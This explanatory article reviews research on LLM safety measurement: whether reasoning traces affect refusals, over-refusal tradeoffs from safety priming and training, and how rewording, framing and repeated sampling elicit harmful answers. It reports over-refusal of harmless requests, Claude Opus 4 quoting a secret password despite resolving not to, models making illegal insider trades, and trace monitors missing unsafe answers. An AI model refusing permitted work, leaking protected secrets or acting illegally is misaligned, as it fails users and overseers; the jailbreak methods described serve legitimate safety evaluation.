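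In a second test, the researchers checked whether the reasoning traces switched between refusal and compliance. Three commercial models labelled each sentence of the traces for 500 requests as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched at least once. For each switch, the researchers generated 100 final answers from the text before it and 100 from the text after it. In 71% to 92% of cases, the share of refusals didn't change significantly, and about three quarters of the switches came when at least 95% of the answers already had the same outcome.

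With 100 answers on each side, a change from an even split has to be about 14 percentage points to reach significance, so some of the switches may have had effects too small to detect. Of the switches with a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the answers in the direction of the new sentence. This suggests that real reconsideration does happen in these traces but is uncommon.

### Answers with and without thinking

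The on/off comparison is the most direct test of whether thinking helps. The researchers generated 32 answers to each request with thinking and 32 without. The majority outcome was the same in both cases for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the set of requests.

Even the lower end of that range is a large effect, since 750 harmful requests would change label at 30%. Thinking didn't improve both measures in any model. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi-4 complied with more harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS refused more of both. Gupta and Tanwisuth saw the same kind of shift with system prompts.

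Lengthening the thinking had much the same effect as switching it on. As the researchers let the reasoning traces run closer to their natural length, most of the models complied more often, while GPT-OSS refused more often. Forcing the models to keep thinking after they would have stopped made little further difference.

The study's abstract says that the outcome is "already strongly predictable" before any visible thinking, but a probe could predict the outcome even if the model needs the thinking to reach it. Similarly, someone with a calculator can predict the result of a pupil's long multiplication, though the pupil still has to work it out on paper. The results for different trace lengths are also evidence against the idea that traces merely justify a decision already made, because if they did, cutting them short shouldn't change the answers.

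Ri and colleagues say that early prediction isn't a fault in itself, since the right decision may be obvious for many requests. They cite studies of ordinary reasoning problems in which the final answer is often detectable at the start for easy questions but much less so for hard ones. They also cite Yin and colleagues (2025), who studied poorly aligned reasoning models. Many of these models recognise harm and keep a strong tendency to refuse through most of the trace, then lose it just before the answer, so the end of the trace evidently has a large effect on whether they refuse.

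The way the researchers switched thinking off is another limitation. They cut the reasoning trace to zero length and made the model answer immediately. Qwen3-8B has a built-in setting for this, but Olmo-3-7B-Think normally writes a trace before it answers. Some of the difference between its results with and without thinking could come from the unfamiliar format.

### Safety text inside the trace

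If a model doesn't consider safety in its reasoning trace, a developer might try to make it do so by inserting text there. Ri and colleagues tested three methods. SafePath starts the trace with "Let's think about safety first." SafeRemind inserts a question about possible harm, up to three times, at points where the model suddenly becomes more certain of its next word. Progressive self-reflection stops the model every 32 tokens to ask whether its text is harmful and discards the latest piece if the reply is yes.

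The table gives the results for SafePath. The first four columns of figures are percentages. The last two give discriminability, calculated from those rates with Gupta and Tanwisuth's formula.

| Model | Harmful answered, before | Harmful answered, after | Harmless refused, before | Harmless refused, after | Discriminability, before | Discriminability, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 | 68.2 | 6.0 | 13.5 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
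| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 | 30.7 | 21.2 | 49.1 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 | 31.9 | 38.5 | 71.9 | 0.36 | −0.11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 | 22.5 | 44.9 | 48.8 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

A five-word safety reminder cut Olmo's compliance with harmful requests by more than half, but the model then refused nearly half of the harmless ones. Phi-4 ended up refusing a larger share of the harmless requests (71.9%) than of the harmful ones (68.1%). Many of the harmless requests mention alarming subjects openly, while the harmful ones are disguised, so the reminder may have drawn attention to the harmless requests.

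Ri and colleagues describe these results as a trade between the two kinds of error. That is mostly right, but it slightly understates the benefit of the primer, which also made Olmo a little better at telling the two sets apart. If the primer had only made Olmo readier to refuse, compliance would have been about 41% when over-refusal rose to 49.1%. Instead, compliance fell to 30.7%. All the values in the table are still far below the average of 2.37 in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, which used easier requests.

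The other two methods gave Olmo and Phi-4 similar results, while self-reflection left Qwen's rates almost unchanged. None of the three made the traces more deliberative. Switches between refusing and complying became rarer in nearly every combination of model and method, and so did the switches that affected the answer. In Phi-4, they fell by as much as 95%. Once the trace contains a warning, the model usually stays cautious.

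### Training a model to reason about a policy

Inserting text is a crude way to get a model to think about safety, and the case for reasoning is stronger when the model is trained to do it. Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model to reason over written safety principles before it decides how to respond, and xAI trained Grok 4.20 in a similar way. A model that learns the rules doesn't have to guess them from examples of refusals. It can, in principle, apply them to requests unlike any in its training data and recognise when they don't apply.

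STAR-1, a public dataset, allows a small-scale test of this idea. A large model wrote reasoning traces guided by a safety policy, and another model selected the best 1,000 for the dataset. Ri and colleagues trained their four models on it. Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests fell from 86.9% to 41.0%, but its over-refusal rose from 6.0% to 45.5%. GPT-OSS's compliance instead rose from 26.5% to 71.7%, and its over-refusal fell from 44.9% to 14.8%. GPT-OSS had been the most cautious of the four before this training, and the traces, which came from a different model, may have overwritten some of OpenAI's safety training.

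Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) provide more favourable evidence in *THINKSAFE*, a method that trains a model on data it writes itself. They put an instruction before each harmful request, telling the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. The model writes a trace and a refusal, and a safety classifier discards anything unsafe. They then train the model to produce the same traces and refusals without the instruction, together with its usual answers to harmless requests.

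With this training, Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell from 38.35% to 7.35%, while its over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 0.40% to 1.20%. Training the same model to refuse after a fixed, perfunctory thought gave a harmful-answer rate of 28.05% and an over-refusal rate of 37.60%. The two methods used different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Lee and colleagues came closer by removing the reasoning traces from the refusals in their own training set and keeping everything else. Their combined error score, which averages three harmful-answer rates with over-refusal, rose from 29.5% to 44.4% in a 7-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek-R1 and from 19.1% to 33.7% in an 8-billion-parameter one. In the smallest Qwen3 model, it fell from 29.6% to 27.0%.

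The Princeton team retested the same method on Qwen3-8B and found a much worse tradeoff. Compliance fell from 86.9% to 30.9%, but over-refusal rose from 6.0% to 44.6%. Their harmless requests were far harder than those in XSTest, which probably explains most of the difference in over-refusal. They also trained for one pass through the data instead of three and used a different classifier to filter it.

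The two teams' results differed widely even for the untrained model. Ri and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B complied with 85.7% of 2,000 WildJailbreak requests, while Lee and colleagues found that it gave harmful answers to 38.35% of what appear to be the same requests. Ri and colleagues counted every answer that wasn't a refusal, whereas Lee and colleagues counted only those that a classifier rated harmful.

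None of the Princeton team's combinations of nine methods and four models improved both compliance and over-refusal. But one method, RAPO, made Olmo better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. RAPO rewards a model for matching the amount of safety analysis in its trace to the risk of the request. It lowered Olmo's compliance from 70.6% to 17.7% and raised its over-refusal from 21.2% to 49.9%. If Olmo had only become more willing to refuse, the same rise in over-refusal would have left compliance at about 40%. Discriminability rose from 0.26 to 0.93, a much larger gain than the primer gave. A developer could in principle keep that gain and make the model less cautious overall, though nobody has shown how to do this with RAPO.

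### The safest models in Huawei's comparison

A larger study, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, January 2026), compared 32 open models from thirteen families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, on about 22,000 prompts from five test sets. The three safest models were GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B, all of which reason before they answer. Li and colleagues, who work at Huawei, take this as support for built-in reasoning, though it may not settle the matter.

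The ranking can't show that reasoning made these models safe, because they also differ from the others in their training data, their age and the effort their developers put into safety. Gemma-3-27B, which has no reasoning mode, was among the top five, while several models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning were among the worst. The ranking uses each model's worst result across several attack settings, so it measures resistance to attack more than behaviour in ordinary use.

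Nor does it include over-refusal. GPT-OSS-20B, first in Huawei's ranking, had the highest over-refusal rate of the four models in the Princeton study.

Ten of the 32 models can run with thinking on or off. On AdvBench, XSTest, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, without the researchers' added attacks, thinking tended to make these models less safe. On the two test sets that include jailbreak templates, thinking made GPT-OSS, GLM-4.5-Air and Seed-OSS safer, but made most of the Qwen3 models and Huawei's own openPangu less safe. The Qwen3 and GPT-OSS results agree with the Princeton results, and Wang and colleagues at Peking University also found Qwen3-8B easier to jailbreak with thinking on.

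Thinking helped most when an attacker had supplied the first words of the model's response. Without a reasoning trace, a model tends to continue from whatever opening it is given, as Qi and colleagues' work on the first few tokens would predict. A trace gives the model time to recover before the answer begins. In one published example, GPT-OSS-20B continued from such an opening into a careful policy analysis, found that the request fell into a prohibited category and refused.

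That example also suggests why GPT-OSS was the only one of the Princeton team's four models that refused more with thinking on. In its trace, the model refers to OpenAI's policy and names the category of violation, as training on a written policy should teach it to do. Perhaps reasoning makes models more cautious if they were trained to look for rule violations, and more compliant if they were trained mostly to solve problems. Neither study tests this explanation.

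In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models, whose training concentrated on problem-solving, with the ordinary chat models they were built from or matched to. In models that had learned to reason by imitating a stronger one, the safety score on a set of adversarial prompts fell from 80% to 20%. In models trained on written-out reasoning, the refusal rate rose from 0.52% to 82.73% when they were asked whether everyday actions were morally wrong. The researchers scored only final answers, so unsafe traces can't explain either result. However, they compared different models rather than the same model with thinking on and off.

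### Unsafe traces and safe answers

Li and colleagues define a safe response more strictly than the Princeton team. They count a response with thinking as safe only if the trace and the answer are both free of harmful content. Without thinking, they judge only the answer, so the thinking mode has an additional way to fail. For SORRY-Bench, they also published separate figures for the trace and the answer in four models, which show how much counting the trace matters. The table shows failure rates in per cent.

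| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on, answer only | Thinking on, trace or answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.79 | 11.48 | 15.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.47 | 9.25 | 15.43 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.03 | 13.30 | 21.88 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.92 | 9.12 | 12.31 |
| Average | 9.30 | 10.79 | 16.31 |

Under Huawei's definition, which scores the reasoning traces as well as the answers, thinking raised the average failure rate by 7.0 percentage points. Counting only the answers, it raised the rate by 1.5 points, so scoring the traces accounts for almost four fifths of the average increase. It explains only part of the increase in the three Qwen models, which all gave more harmful answers with thinking on. Qwen3-32B's rate of harmful answers nearly doubled, while GLM-4.5-Air gave fewer harmful answers with thinking on.

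The same figures show that the safety of the trace is only loosely connected to the safety of the answer. On average, 5.4% of responses had an unsafe trace and an unsafe answer, and 5.5% had an unsafe trace but a safe answer. Another 5.4% had a trace that the judge rated safe but an unsafe answer, so someone who monitored only the traces would have missed half of the unsafe answers.

The judge probably mislabeled some of the traces it rated unsafe. Li and colleagues found that it sometimes flags a trace merely for discussing a harmful scenario, even when the model goes on to refuse. In their example, the judge rated the same refusal safe about 80% of the time, controversial 10% and unsafe 10%. They took a majority vote over nine runs, which removes most of these random errors. If each run had a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time, but voting doesn't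 help when the judge misreads the same trace every time.

Other unsafe traces are dangerous even if the final answer is safe. In another of Huawei's examples, a Qwen3 model listed the steps of making a weapon in its trace and then declined in its answer. Anyone who runs an open model can read the trace, so the refusal doesn't keep those steps from them. If a product hides its traces, users see only the answer. Developers therefore need to know the rates of both unsafe traces and unsafe answers, and anyone comparing modes should state which rate they used.

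### Claude with its reasoning switched off

There is less evidence on commercial models, because few outsiders have tested them with reasoning both on and off. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published results from running their own safety tests on the other company's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models, with reasoning on by default, and repeated some of the tests with it off. Both companies relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

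On a version of StrongREJECT with 60 prohibited questions in about 20 disguises each, the reasoning models (OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and both Claude models) did best. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't reason first, were clearly easier to jailbreak. Like Huawei's ranking, this compares different models, not the same model with thinking on and off. Claude also seemed slightly weaker than o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI read through the failures by hand and attributed most of the gap to mistakes by its automated grader, which often marked a response as a failure when Claude had steered the user towards something lawful instead of refusing outright.

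The result that favours switching reasoning off comes from a different kind of test. The model had to act as a maths tutor who guides students without giving them the answer, and the prompts were designed to persuade it to give the answer anyway. Sonnet 4 without reasoning did extremely well and beat Opus 4 with reasoning by a wide margin. In its summary, OpenAI says Claude did better with reasoning disabled in one jailbreak scenario, apparently this one.

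This is weak evidence about harmful requests because giving away a maths answer isn't dangerous. The test measures how well a model keeps to its instructions under pressure. The detailed comparison is also between two different Claude models. Still, some of the most effective prompts gave plausible reasons for an exception, such as a claim to be a fellow tutor checking the teaching method. A model that thinks carefully about such a reason may be more likely to accept it.

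Another test shows that a good trace doesn't guarantee a good answer. Opus 4 had to keep a password secret from a user who asked it to repeat its instructions. In its trace, the model correctly identified the request as a trick and resolved not to reveal the password. It then quoted the password while explaining to the user that the input didn't match it.

### Larger models

These Claude and OpenAI models are all more than a year old, and the four in the Princeton study have only 7 to 20 billion parameters. Ri and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models might behave differently, though they cite earlier work in which size alone didn't make refusals reliable. Size didn't seem to solve the problem in Huawei's tests either, where thinking raised the rate of harmful answers more in Qwen3-32B than in Qwen3-8B.

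The best evidence on stronger models is a small comparison in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse. It tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 with reasoning on and off. Reasoning changed the share of responses in which the model itself declined by at most 1.5 percentage points. It had more effect on the style of some refusals. In Qwen3-32B, refusals without any explanation fell from 18.3% to 8.9%, and those that gave an ethical reason rose from 75.4% to 82.9%. The other models didn't consistently show this pattern.

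Thinking could have changed many individual decisions even though the overall refusal rate changed so little. If a model with thinking on refused 50 requests it would otherwise have answered, and answered 50 it would otherwise have refused, its refusal rate would stay the same. Whether it had become safer would depend on which requests were in each group.

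## One harmful request in five wordings

A tester can also reword the request itself while keeping its context the same. Most benchmarks use only one wording per request. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent five models 370 harmful requests, each in five wordings, and concluded that testing only one wording makes models look safer than they are. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because five wordings give a model more chances to fail than one.

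### Keeping the meaning the same

The requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench and covered physical harm, cyberattacks, fraud and violent crime. Zhou and colleagues added four versions to the standard English wording:

- a paraphrase, which they made by machine-translating the request into a distant language, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back again
- a Chinese translation
- a mixed version, in which the sentence is English but the noun phrases are Chinese
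- an indirect version, which turns the request into a hypothetical or roundabout question

The researchers prepared every version of the requests in advance and sent the same text to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. If each model had reworded the requests itself, some models would have refused, and the results would have depended partly on how well each one could reword. Google Translate, which doesn't refuse harmful text, did the translation for the first three versions. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the indirect ones, although it was also one of the models tested.

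Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared each version with the original request. It found the same intent in 91.9% of the paraphrases, 93.8% of the translations and 94.1% of the mixed versions, but in only 82.4% of the indirect ones. Some indirect versions had become abstract questions that a model could reasonably answer.

Claude also judged the responses and counted one as harmful only if it gave practically useful help. Its labels closely matched those of a human annotator on a sample of 185 responses, including the Chinese ones. All five models received the same system prompt, so even the standard wording was not tested on its own. They ran at temperature 0, which makes a model always choose the most probable next token.

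### No wording was always the most dangerous

The table shows the percentage of the 370 requests that received a harmful answer. The averages in the second-to-last column are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Standard | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed | Indirect | Average of the four rewordings | At least one of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 7.3 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 16.8 |
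| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 10.8 | 13.6 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 9.0 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 6.8 | 14.9 | 25.1 |

The Chinese wording led to harmful answers most often in GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, the paraphrase did in GPT-4o, and the standard wording did in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhou and colleagues compared each rewording with the standard one in each model, for a total of 20 comparisons. Six differences were statistically significant, and five of those were reductions in harmful answers. The sixth was an increase for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, where 24 requests got a harmful answer only in Chinese and 2 got one only in the standard wording. In many of the comparisons few labels changed, so the test could have missed moderate effects.

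The last column is evidence against testing only one wording. Depending on the model, between 5.4% and 13.0% of the 370 requests drew a safe response in the standard wording but a harmful answer in at least one other. Among only the requests that were safe in the standard wording, the range is about 6% to 15%. The combined rate also exceeded the rate for the worst single wording, by between 3.3 percentage points (GPT-4o-mini) and 12.9 points (Gemini 2.5 Pro).

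Rewordings that changed the meaning don't seem to explain the effect. When the researchers excluded every version that had failed the intent check, Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined rate fell only from 27.8% to 25.9%, and the rates for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 stayed the same.

But three of the five models gave more harmful answers to the standard wording than to the average single rewording, with rates of 14.9% and 9.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only the two GPT models looked safer in the standard wording, by 1.5 and 0.5 points. Rewording a request sometimes turned a harmful answer into a safe one and sometimes did the reverse. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to 55 requests in the standard wording and to 24 in the mixed version, so at least 31 of the 55 got safe answers when their nouns were in Chinese.

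### Why the combined rate can only rise

Zhou and colleagues count a request as a failure if any of its five wordings draws a harmful answer. This set of failures is the union of the five separate sets. If *p*ᵢ is the failure rate for wording *i*, then

max(*p*₁, …, *p*₅) ≤ union ≤ *p*₁ + … + *p*₅.

Suppose each wording fails on 5% of requests. If the same requests fail every time, the union is also 5%. If the failures are independent, the union is

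1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵ ≈ 22.6%,

and if no request fails twice, it is 25%. In all these cases the model is equally safe on any single wording. The union can never be lower than the worst wording, and it equals the worst wording only if that wording catches every failure. The researchers' confidence intervals for the gap exclude zero in all five models, but the gap could not have been negative, so this is weaker evidence than it would be for an ordinary difference.

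Under the opposite rule, a request would count as a failure only if all five wordings drew harmful answers, and the standard wording would seem to overstate the failure rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate under this rule could be no higher than 6.5%, its rate for the mixed version.

Zhou and colleagues argue that their result is not just an effect of trying more often. They calculate that the unions would have been between 26% and 58% if the five wordings had failed independently, whereas the observed ones were between 12% and 28%. This shows that the failures overlap, but repeated sampling of a single wording would also produce overlapping failures, because some requests are much more likely to draw a harmful answer than others. Suppose a model answers one request in ten half the time and always refuses the rest. Its failure rate is 5% on each try. Over five tries with the same wording, the union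 is 0.10 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 9.7%, far below the 22.6% expected if the failures were independent.

The researchers also estimate how many wordings a test needs. On average, one wording picked at random finds 53% of the failures that at least one of the five finds, and three wordings find 85%. All five find 100% by definition, so these figures depend on stopping at five. Ten wordings would probably find more failures in total, and each wording's share would be smaller. The standard wording finds about 58% on average, slightly more than a random choice.

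### What the resampling control rules out

A control experiment provides better evidence that wording matters. Zhou and colleagues sent the standard wording of each of the 370 requests five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, again at temperature 0. The responses still varied a little, and 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeats differed in their text, but no request changed from a safe response to a harmful one in either model. The true rate of such changes is therefore probably below about 1%, whereas rewording produced new failures in 9.2% of requests for GPT-4o-mini and 6.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Neither randomness at temperature 0 nor inconsistent judging can explain the new failures in these two models.

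The control didn't include the other three models, among them Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had by far the largest gap between the union and the worst wording. The researchers also resampled only the standard wording, so the reworded requests might have given less stable results.

A larger uncertainty comes from the temperature. Many products run models at temperatures above 0, where a model might answer a borderline request three times in ten. At temperature 0, it will nearly always give that request the same response, so repeating it reveals little, but a small change of wording could still change whether the model answers. Five wordings at temperature 0 might therefore find mostly the same borderline requests as five samples of the standard wording at an ordinary temperature. A researcher could test this by taking those five samples and comparing the set of requests answered at least once with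 the set from one sample of each wording. Zhou and colleagues leave higher temperatures to future work.

### Sending the same request again

If the model gives token *i* a raw score *s*ᵢ, then at temperature *T* it chooses that token with probability

exp(*s*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/*T*).

Suppose a model can open its response in only two ways. At temperature 1, it has a 99% chance of using the opening that leads to a refusal and a 1% chance of using the one that leads to a harmful answer. The chance of the harmful opening falls to about 0.14% at temperature 0.7 and rises to about 9% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the model always refuses.

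Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much this randomness affects responses to harmful requests. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each of 876 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench 20 times, using five random seeds (the starting numbers for the random choices) at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model.

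For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also calculated how often a single response's label would differ from the majority label of the 20. With all four temperatures combined, it would differ for about 7.6% of requests. When the comparison was with the majority of five responses at the same temperature, the labels differed 1.3% of the time at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1.

These errors can make a model look safer or less safe, since a single response may be a refusal where the model usually complies, or the reverse. Over many requests, the share of compliant responses in one run is an unbiased estimate of the average compliance rate at that temperature. A benchmark that sends each request once can therefore measure the average fairly well, but it can't reliably identify which requests the model will answer. Full compliance across the four models was lowest at temperature 1,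 at 3.0%, though Larsen suspects that some high-temperature responses were too incoherent to count as help.

Many of the unstable labels involved partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as compliance, the average share of requests whose label changed fell from 24.9% to 17.8%. Counting it as refusal lowered the share to 11.4%. Instability was also concentrated in requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which models may not consistently classify as harmful. Larsen defined a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By that definition, 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

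Larsen's results also limit how far we can generalise Zhou and colleagues' control. At temperature 0, between 4.9% and 12.0% of requests changed label over five repeats, whereas in Zhou and colleagues' test none became harmful. The small models may be less stable, and three labels allow more changes than two. Part of the difference comes from the judge, which ran at a higher temperature in Larsen's study. It gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 Qwen 2.5 requests that got five identical responses.

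### One try or many

A model that rarely gives a harmful answer on a single try can still be likely to give one over many tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 2 on 100 harmful requests. About 20% of single responses were harmful across most sampling settings, but the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer in 49 tries rose with the temperature. At higher temperatures, some requests became less likely to get a harmful answer, while others that had almost no chance of getting one now had a small chance. A request with a 2% chance on each try has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 49 tries.

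Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the two rates measure different things, and that treating them as equivalent is like comparing two-year survival with one medical treatment to three-year survival with another. Zhou and colleagues' main comparison has the same problem, because it compares one try with the standard wording to five tries with different wordings.

The single-response rate measures the risk when a person sends a request once. Someone determined to get a harmful answer can keep trying and needs only one success, so the union is a better measure of that risk. In Larsen's data, 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model produced full compliance at least once in 20 tries, and the other 87% never did. For half of the 454, an attacker would need to ask only about twice on average.

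Repeating a request can draw harmful answers from a model that looks safe when asked once. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B without changing their wording. With one response per request, the model gave no harmful answers. With 100 responses per request at temperature 0.8, half of the requests drew at least one answer that a judge rated harmful. If every request had the same chance of drawing a harmful answer, a rate of only 0.7% per response would produce this result. The judge's rare mistakes also accumulate over 100 responses, so some of these requests may not have drawn a harmful answer at all.

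Chouldechova and colleagues got a similar result with 160 requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. They sent each request 50 times to Llama 2 7B at temperature 2, and 83% succeeded at least once, close to the 88% the earlier study reported for its best jailbreak. They also found that many of the requests were not harmful, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps, so the 83% overstates the danger.

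### Small changes to refused requests

Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, tested a larger number of small changes on two OpenAI models. The study started with malware-related requests, 65 that GPT-4o had refused and 66 that GPT-4.1 had refused. Each request had 25 variants, which gave the model a role, changed the amount of detail, added limits, or made the request hypothetical or more abstract.

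GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the variants and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. However, GPT-4o gave partial or full help with at least one variant of 27.7% of the original requests, and GPT-4.1 did so for 31.8%. If every try had the same independent chance of failure, 25 tries per request would have produced at least one failure for 67% of requests with GPT-4o and 74% with GPT-4.1. The failures were concentrated in certain requests, and the type of content requested mattered more than how the request was changed. GPT-4.1 gave at least partial help with 24.0% of the variants that asked for a ransom note, 9.3% of those that asked for a program to record keystrokes and none of those that asked for malware code.

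Heverin concludes that tests with one prompt systematically overestimate safety, but the design could hardly have produced any other result. The models had initially refused every request in the study, so the failure rate could only go up. A fair sample would also have included requests that the models answered at first, because they would have refused some of those after rewording. Heverin also did not resend the original requests 25 times, so some of the failures may have come from random variation in the models' responses alone.

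Some variants also changed what the user was asking for. A high-level, non-operational description of malware is less dangerous than the program itself, so a model that gives the description but refuses to write the program may be behaving as its developer intended. Heverin classified all the responses by hand, and no second person checked which ones counted as partial help.

### Adding a phrase before the request

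Framing adds a sentence before the request without changing the request itself. Xie and colleagues included 20 linguistic variations in SORRY-Bench, including changes of language and dialect. In 2025 an independent researcher used the benchmark's 440 basic requests to test nine short framings, such as flattery, urgency, a threat and an instruction to answer as an expert. Six open models from the GPT-OSS, Llama and Qwen families responded to each version 16 times at temperature 0.7.

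Only the expert framing reliably increased compliance on average across all six models. Typical compliance rose by 18.5% in the Llama models and 40.5% in the Qwen models, but fell by 30.0% in the GPT-OSS models. These are relative changes, so a 40% increase would raise a compliance rate from 20% to 28%. All nine framings lowered compliance in the GPT-OSS models, by 28% to 41%. Flattery lowered compliance in all three model families.

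An offer to share notes and a threat to end the conversation both made GPT-OSS more careful by almost the same amount, which is hard to explain. The presence of added text may matter more than its meaning, as the "helpful" system prompt seemed to suggest in SORRY-Bench's own experiments. Or any pressure on the model may resemble a jailbreak attempt. Testing a neutral sentence of the same length would help separate these explanations, but the test didn't include one. The judge was also one of the GPT-OSS models being tested. The 16 runs used the same 440 requests, so they show that the changes weren't due to random sampling, but not that the changes would hold for other requests.

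### Harmless requests change too

Zhou and colleagues repeated their experiment with the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. Between 6% and 18% of these prompts were answered in the standard wording but refused in at least one other wording.

| Model | Harmful requests with a new harmful answer, % | Harmless requests with a new refusal, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 7.0 | 6.0 |
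| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.4 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.2 | 18.0 |

The researchers suggest that rewording makes refusals unstable in general and doesn't specifically weaken safety. This fits the results for harmful requests, where rewording often produced safer responses. But the figures for harmless requests also count a request if any of its wordings produced the result, so adding wordings could only raise them.

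Translation may have caused some of the new refusals. If the Chinese version of a request to kill a Python process uses the word for taking a life, the prompt is more alarming than the original and the model may have good reason to hesitate. Zhou and colleagues report how well the harmful requests kept their meaning, but not how well the harmless ones did. Rephrasing the prompts only in English would avoid most of this problem. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) uses groups of paraphrases with the same harmless intent, because benchmarks such as XSTest normally test each prompt separately and can't show whether a small rewording would turn an answer into a refusal.

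### Published prompts that some models fail more often

Once researchers publish a test, its prompts can end up in the training data of later models. This is called contamination. It should normally make models look safer than they are, because they may learn to refuse the published wording without becoming equally careful with other wordings. The prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench may also be easy to refuse because, according to *Intent Laundering* (2026), they contain far more phrases that give away harmful intent than real malicious requests do.

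*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) offers some evidence for the usual pattern. It replaces the prompts in a 2024 safety benchmark with newly written ones. Fourteen models responded to both sets in English, and the same judge gave 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for partial help and 0 for compliance. Scores averaged 0.06 lower on the new prompts. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 0.69 to 0.49 and Kimi K2 from 0.81 to 0.62, while Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored slightly higher. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both sets, but only because filters blocked every prompt before it reached them. Contamination may not be the main cause of the lower scores, because half of the new prompts add an appeal to authority and some cover new kinds of risk.

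The opposite can also happen. Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* examines a scenario, first published in November 2023, in which a model has a chance to commit illegal insider trading. Aithos, a foundation that studies how reliably AI systems make decisions, wrote 200 paraphrases of the scenario. Fifty were much shorter than the original, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. Each model responded to every version 100 times.

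Llama 3.3 made the illegal trade in more than 85% of runs with the published text but almost never with the much shorter versions. Qwen 3 made it in about 31% of runs with the published text and close to 0% with much shorter or much longer versions. Mistral, Mistral 3, Qwen 2 and Claude Haiku 3 also did worst near the published text. Llama 2 failed more often as the text got longer, and the published text didn't stand out. Claude Sonnet 4 never made the trade. For Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3, a test that used only the published text would have made the models look less safe than they were on many of the paraphrases.

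Aithos's own results cast doubt on its suggestion that the scenario entered the newer models' training data and created a narrow blind spot. Some of the older models finished training before the scenario was published, yet they still failed most often on wordings close to the published text. Aithos suggests that, in those cases, the text's length and structure happen to encourage the illegal trade. The same explanation could apply to Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 without any contamination. Qwen 3 also failed about as often on paraphrases of similar length as on the original, which we would not expect if it had memorised particular wording.

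The much shorter versions may also be easier to pass, because they have less room for the details that made the illegal trade tempting. The scenario became well known because GPT-4 often made that trade. Aithos describes all 200 versions as equivalent in meaning but reports no check like the one Zhou and colleagues made. Its account of Llama 3.3 is also inconsistent: one passage says the model almost never failed on much longer versions, and another says it often did.

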